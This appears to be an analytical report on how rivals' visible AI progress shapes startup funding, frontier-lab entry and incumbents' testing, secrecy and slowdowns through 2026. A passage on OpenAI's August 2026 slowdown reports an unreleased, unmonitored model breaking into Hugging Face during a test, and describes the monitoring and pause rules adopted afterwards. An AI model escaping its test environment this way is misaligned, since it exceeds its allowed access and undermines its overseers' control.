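The founders mostly say the leading companies are neglecting something. LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and he had clashed with Meta's management over research direction. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel and wants systems that learn from their own experience. Sutskever wanted to work away from commercial pressure. None of them describes starting a company as a response to a rival's breakthrough, although founders looking for money have a reason to present their ideas as original.

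Visible progress may have had more influence on the people funding new companies. Investors have been willing to fund a company based only on its founder's record. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, counted at least nine AI companies worldwide that reached a valuation of $1 billion within six months of their founding in 2026. Most had no product or revenue. Lin Junyang, who had led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, left Alibaba in March and registered a company in May. By August, investors valued it at about $2 billion.

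Some investors approach potential founders long before they start a company. Heather Gorham of the venture firm Flying Fish contacted Silver in early 2024, hoping to invest if he ever left Google DeepMind. Her firm later made the first investment in Ineffable (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Chip suppliers have a different motive, because they sell to whoever enters. Nvidia backed four of Huxiu's nine companies, and put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence in a deal that also gives the startup priority access to Nvidia's next chips.

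The first models from these laboratories are well behind the leading ones. Reflection's, released in October 2026, scored 30 on an index of general ability, while the fifth-best model scored 54. FutureSearch expects Thinking Machines to have the most computing power of the six by the end of 2028, but only about a tenth of what OpenAI plans for its Stargate data centres. FutureSearch concludes that anyone investing in these companies must doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic would win first.

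Investors might have other reasons to invest, such as hoping that a larger company will buy the startup. The forecasts may also be too pessimistic, since DeepSeek released a model near the frontier only 18 months after its founding. And a ranking of language models is a poor test of AMI Labs, which is deliberately building a different kind of AI. But if the forecasts are roughly right, most of these companies are already increasing competition for researchers and chips but won't compete for the lead for years, if ever.

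### ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1 as signals

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a rare case in which the visibility of AI rose much faster than its capability. ChatGPT came from a family of models that had finished training in early 2022, and developers could already use closely related models. The release let anyone try such a model for free by typing into a text box.

Investors responded by funding generative AI companies. In the first Stanford count, the number of newly funded generative AI companies rose from 56 in 2022 to 99 in 2023. The four laboratories that started in the spring and summer of 2023 did so during this increase.

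R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, suggested that entering the race might cost much less than people had believed. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests, and cost roughly one twenty-seventh as much to use as o1-preview. DeepSeek also published the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others could run and modify it. The final training of the underlying model had reportedly cost $5.6 million, and the later stage that taught it to reason cost about $294,000. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares these sums with Stanford estimates of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1.

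That impression was partly wrong. The $5.6 million excluded the cost of earlier research and failed experiments, and analysts later doubted DeepSeek's figures. A newcomer that budgeted around them would have run out of money quickly.

The reaction also came late, so investors evidently do not always notice an advance when it becomes public. DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure in December 2024, and specialists discussed R1 as soon as it appeared. But public attention peaked only on 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value that day.

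Taboga compares R1 with Kimi K3, a model Moonshot released in July 2026. K3 also came close to the best American models, but its price was in the same range as theirs.

| Change in price | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (another Chinese laboratory) | not listed | −17.1% |

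The overall falls after R1 and K3 were almost the same, but different companies lost the most. Taboga suggests that investors took R1 as news about how much computing power AI needs, which hurt chipmakers, and K3 as news of another supplier, which hurt similar laboratories. Alibaba and Tencent, which also build models but have other large businesses, lost little. If this is right, K3 was a warning to would-be entrants that a laboratory that sells only its model is easily undercut. Taboga cautions that other news, including company earnings and a renewed conflict between the United States and Iran, also moved prices in these periods.

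### What happened after R1

Investors' average deal grew by 46 per cent in 2025, and Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first round, more than 300 times DeepSeek's reported training cost. If investors had still believed that frontier AI was cheap, they could have funded many small challengers instead. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

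It is hard to find a frontier laboratory that was founded because of DeepSeek's R1. Safe Superintelligence and Reflection predate the model. Thinking Machines launched a month after R1's release, but its founder, Mira Murati, had left OpenAI the previous September. AMI Labs and Ineffable started in late 2025 to pursue other approaches. Reflection comes closest to a direct response, since it presented itself in October 2025 as an American developer of open models that would compete with DeepSeek.

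Existing companies reacted more clearly. Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax released more open-weight models, and OpenAI released some too. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), OpenAI also cut prices twice within days of the reaction to R1. The cuts would have made it less profitable to enter the market with a similar model.

It is harder to tell how governments respond to AI advances. China announced a $138 billion state-backed fund for AI and other technologies on 6 March 2025, six weeks after R1's release, but a fund that large probably took longer than six weeks to plan. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, with up to $500 billion for data centres, on 21 January. R1 can't have been the cause, because it had been released only a day earlier and most investors didn't notice it for several more days.

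R1 may have encouraged entry more slowly, by showing that customers would use a newcomer's model. Taboga tracked OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 per cent of its traffic in the week of R1's release, 62 per cent a year later and 23 per cent in July 2026. Their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold because total traffic grew so fast. So newcomers could gain customers without taking them from the leaders, unlike in a patent race with a single prize. But OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, so these figures exaggerate how open the wider market is.

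### Other explanations for entry and funding

Investors put less into risky companies when interest rates are high, because safe investments then pay well. Central banks raised rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, which can explain much of the fall in total AI investment in those years, but not why funding for generative AI grew about sevenfold at the same time. Nor can it explain why AI's share of venture capital kept rising, since higher rates affect other startups too.

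Cheaper tools and computing reduce the money needed to start any kind of company. An entrepreneur can now use AI to write code and advertisements, for example. This probably explains much of the growth that Bena and colleagues and the Chinese study found, since so many of the new firms are small. It explains less at the frontier, where costs have risen.

Former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta started most of the laboratories discussed here. Four of the six co-founders who joined Silver in 2026 had also worked at Google DeepMind. These founders took with them knowledge that outsiders could not get from test scores, and disputes inside their old companies influenced when they left. Investors probably offered them such large sums because visible success had made anyone who contributed to it more valuable.

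Newcomers can train a model on a better model's answers, a method called *distillation*. OpenAI suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. The claims remain contested. If they are true, releasing a product gives competitors training data that they couldn't get from news about it.

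Taboga gives reasons to doubt that distillation is enough to catch up. Companies hide most of their models' reasoning, and a distilled copy learns what to do only in situations that the original encounters. If the copy has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. When ε is 0.5 per cent, that is 5 per cent over ten steps but 63 per cent over 200, and the copy has not learned how to recover from its mistakes. Distillation might therefore bring a newcomer close to the leader on short tests but leave it well behind on long tasks.

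### Isolating the effect of visibility

The two startup studies compare industries or places that could make more or less use of AI. People there learned what AI could do at the same time as they gained a cheap new tool, so neither study can show which led them to start companies. *AI as a Signal* (Cogliati, 2025), a thesis on startup funding, compares ChatGPT with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models. This is closer to a comparison of visibility, because mainly specialists noticed the Transformer. But the two events are five years apart, and money, technology and interest rates all changed in between.

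A better study would keep the technology the same and vary only the date on which people learn about it. Hegde and colleagues were able to do this for patents because the same invention became public at different times in America and Europe. For AI, an evaluator such as METR could finish testing several models, choose at random how many weeks to wait before publishing each result, and then see whether investment follows the date of the test or the date of publication. The companies would have to keep quiet about their models in the meantime, and they would be reluctant to do so.

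Even then, the study would work better for funding than for frontier entry. Only six of the laboratories in FutureSearch's list started between March 2024 and August 2026, or about 2.5 a year. If laboratories started at random at that rate, about one year in nine would have five or more, so even a doubling after a major advance would be hard to detect. Researchers could instead show investors the same business plan with randomly assigned news about a rival's progress and ask how much they would invest. That would isolate the news's effect on their willingness to invest, although investors can say yes in a survey much more easily than they can commit a billion dollars.

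## How AI developers changed speed, safety and secrecy when rivals advanced

Few newcomers get close to the leading AI companies quickly, so for now visible progress probably affects safety mainly through the companies already in the lead. Some have hurried a release, shortened their tests or published less while a rival was advancing. It is harder to show that the rival was the reason, because companies rarely admit to cutting corners and the insiders who accuse them are often anonymous.

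### Google after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a similar system, LaMDA, which it had kept from general release partly because it feared damaging its reputation. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023, the newspaper described a presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and create a "green lane" for faster reviews of whether its products were fair and ethical. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release.

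Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that a manager had overruled staff who thought Bard was not ready. The manager replied that senior leaders had judged it appropriate to launch Bard as a limited experiment, with extra safeguards and warnings to users.

Google already had the technology when ChatGPT appeared, so its own progress can't easily explain why it relaxed its reviews that winter. ChatGPT showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, so Google may have accepted more risk partly because the danger to its reputation looked smaller.

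### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Chivers, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025), some of whom said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

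OpenAI had promised to give its models extra training on specially prepared data to check how far somebody could misuse them, for instance to develop a biological weapon. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, weaker models. Testers also worked on unfinished versions that OpenAI then kept changing, which a former employee called bad practice. OpenAI said the tested versions were nearly identical to the final ones.

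OpenAI's main defence was that automated tests had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which tested o3 for OpenAI before its release, gave some independent support to the complaints. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR worked "in a relatively short time" with simple tools and expected that more effort would have revealed higher performance.

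METR's statement supports the sources' account of how short the tests were, but not their explanation. Another possible reason is that progress now comes in smaller steps. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that it could improve reasoning models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. Each small release might need less testing than a new generation like GPT-4. But if each got a week, OpenAI would need 26 releases to match the time it spent testing GPT-4.

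Small steps can also go without full testing. Under the framework, OpenAI ordinarily adds no safety measures when it adapts a model it has already judged to be below the danger threshold, unless it has reason to expect a significant gain in ability. Several smaller gains could add up to a dangerous one if the company looked at each separately.

OpenAI concluded that o3 was below that threshold in all three areas it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. This is reassuring only if the tests were long enough to find what the model could do. Outsiders can't easily judge that, and even staff may struggle to. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that people inside OpenAI could not really tell what safety work the company had promised or whether anyone had done it.

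### Rules that depend on what rivals do

A company can also decide in advance how it will respond to a less careful rival. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development.

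If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it may then go ahead only if

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

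OpenAI says the last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". A company that follows it can't become the least careful developer, but it could still weaken its safeguards a great deal. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 per cent of attempts at misuse, and a rival released an equally capable model whose safeguards stopped 20 per cent, OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 25 per cent and still meet the condition.

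The first condition is therefore more important, and it is easier to meet the worse a rival behaves. If criminals can already use an unprotected model, another poorly protected one adds little danger. The condition also applies to each company separately, so ten developers could each add a risk too small to count as meaningful but together add a large one.

OpenAI can use the clause only after learning how a rival safeguards its model. A rival that can show its safeguards are strong removes the justification for OpenAI to lower its own. If a rival discloses what its model can do but not what safeguards it has, other developers may suspect that the safeguards are weak but be unable to confirm it.

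Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions in a less-noticed way. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this as a change in its rules, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

Other companies have also said that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic said that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and that it would then press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protections.

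Some loosening of these rules does not concern rivals. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). It now handles that risk through other policies.

The *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach in May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. By then the company had a model that might have reached the Critical level, and it strengthened its safeguards instead of using the clause.

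### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it disclosed a lot about what the model could do but little about how to build such a model. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, which helped defenders repair vulnerable software. According to Ding, it published summaries of the model's test scores but sent details of unrepaired flaws privately to the people who could fix them.

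OpenAI widened its own cybersecurity programme a week later, on 14 April, but it had been running the programme since 5 February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had clearly noticed Anthropic's news by 21 April, when he made his "fear-based marketing" remark, but the remark doesn't show that the news changed OpenAI's plans.

Even if Anthropic's news prompted the expansion, OpenAI might not have taken more risk as a result. Ding counts a rival's faster research as an added danger, but doesn't count better tools for defenders as one. More users mean more chances of misuse, but offering defensive tools sooner doesn't necessarily mean a company tested its next model less.

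By early August, four months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. It is unclear whether Anthropic's success sped this up. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity plan that such abilities are unlikely to stay within a few American labs for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. Keeping a model from the public may therefore give defenders a head start of only months.

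### The Navier–Stokes rumours

The Navier–Stokes episode in September 2026 is better evidence of a reaction, because OpenAI said rumours of a rival's success were one reason for its effort. It also shows how fast a company can now respond. OpenAI published its proof a week after hearing the rumours, whereas Google took 16 weeks to give the public access to its ChatGPT competitor. This is partly because releasing a product to millions of people involves much more than writing a proof, but OpenAI could also start using AI agents immediately instead of hiring people.

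Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI still disagree about whether the company also picked up part of the method he and Levent Alpöge were using. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, but the company told Live Science that his prompts could not have influenced its model.

The pair kept working after losing the race. On 20 November they released a proof that fluid speeds can grow without limit even when no outside force acts on the fluid, as Terence Tao described on his blog. OpenAI's proof had needed such a force, so the harder case without one was still unsolved.

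Neither side had to weigh speed against the risk of an accident when working on the proof. The episode therefore shows that news of a rival can make a company work harder, but not that it will make the company less careful with a dangerous system.

### Publishing less and holding models back

Companies have become more secretive about their methods as competition has grown. In its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, and cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety. The Washington Post reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told researchers in February 2023 to share papers only after turning the work into products. ChatGPT had been released three months earlier.

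The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The company replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A six-month delay can preserve that ability, but it is long enough to make a paper much less useful to a competitor.

Most of these companies still advertise what their models can do, which probably keeps up the pressure on established rivals and makes it harder for newcomers to join the race.

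Companies also keep some of their strongest models, or parts of them, from the public. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI was planning a broad release of Astra but would give only a small group of testers its most powerful cyber capabilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). OpenAI had seen signs of those capabilities at least 26 days earlier. Before the release, it had also begun training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the public could be more than one step behind the company.

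Hidden progress includes the AI that companies use to build more AI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that its researchers had run more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because AI agents now solved many of those problems. But more than half of the tasks that the agents completed in four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention.

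Safety measures that delay releases, such as the limits on Astra, could also make it harder for companies to slow down together. These measures lengthen the lag that, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, tempts firms to cheat.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI's clearest slowdown followed an accident in the summer of 2026, when one of its own unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

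Astra, a different model, then did unexpectedly well in tests of coding and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out cyber abilities at the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and its framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

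Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tried smaller ones.

OpenAI also began checking the internal activity of its most capable models at every step of their output. If a serious alarm goes off and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers. Because OpenAI monitors only some of its computing, the share of its total computing power is smaller than Constantin's phrase "a fifth of the machine" suggests.

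OpenAI attributed all of this to its own accident, model and rapid internal progress, and named no rival. It had not monitored the model that escaped, despite two years of gradual improvement in public models, and acted only after a surprise. It had also expected to revise its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra may have reached that level before the revision.

The slowdown was real but limited, and OpenAI sped up some of its work soon afterwards.

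| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced a pause in work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week training pause and the hold on its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Started training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 1 September | Rated Astra's cyber abilities Critical, and heard the Navier–Stokes rumours |
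| 28 September | Called for written safety evidence before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues |
| 16 November | Announced that four outside groups would assess its safety work from inside the company |

It is unclear whether the run that began on 28 August was the one OpenAI had paused. The record number of experiments in mid-August suggests that pausing one kind of training does not necessarily slow research as a whole.

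OpenAI's commitment to safety staff is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The later steps could do more for the safety margin. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the company's long-term goal as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe, similar to those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first groups to work inside the company. They will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. To know whether OpenAI is keeping to an agreed pace, rivals would also need someone to report on its speed.

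### Proposals to slow down together

In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had more than 1,300 signatories by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

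Progress evidently worried the employees behind the letter, but they may have been reacting to progress the public couldn't see, because employees know about unreleased models and how much of the research is now done by AI. That possibility weakens their letter as evidence that visible progress makes developers careful.

Amodei went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI labs, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

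He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

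Unlike the letter, the delay directly disadvantages the company, so it is stronger evidence of restraint. But it may do little to slow the field. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue in the meantime.

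That estimate covers only when dangerous AI arrives. Six more weeks of security and alignment work might make Anthropic's own model safer even if the delay barely postponed dangerous capabilities. But if rivals used those weeks to catch up, Anthropic could have less room for caution with the model it builds afterward.

### Whether rivals caused the changes

A company's explanation for its behaviour is most convincing when the company gains nothing by giving it. OpenAI cited competition as a reason to hide GPT-4's details, and revealed that rumours of somebody else's success helped to start its Navier–Stokes effort. Neither statement improved its reputation, so both are fairly good evidence that rivals affect secrecy and how hard companies race. Companies do gain from saying that they slowed down for safety, but OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay were expensive enough to make that explanation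 plausible.

The evidence on testing is weaker. Google's faster reviews in early 2023 are the strongest example, because they began within weeks of ChatGPT's release and Google already had a similar system. People inside OpenAI blamed competitors for changes to its testing in 2025, but smaller and more frequent releases could explain part of the change. It is also unclear from these accounts whether the companies were reacting to a rival's visible progress or to the ordinary pressure of competing for the same customers. Companies that could not see each other's models might have hurried too, as the structural biologists did when they only suspected that they had rivals.

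The known cases are also a biased sample. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released dozens of models since 2023, but journalists mostly write about the few times a rival seemed to react. A company that saw a competitor's news and kept to its schedule would leave almost no public record.

Ding suggests comparing companies' public warnings with a confidential log of all their safety evaluations, kept by an oversight body or outside evaluator. If the log also included the planned length of each test, whoever kept it could see whether companies shortened their tests after a rival's release, and whether they did so more often when the release was a surprise.
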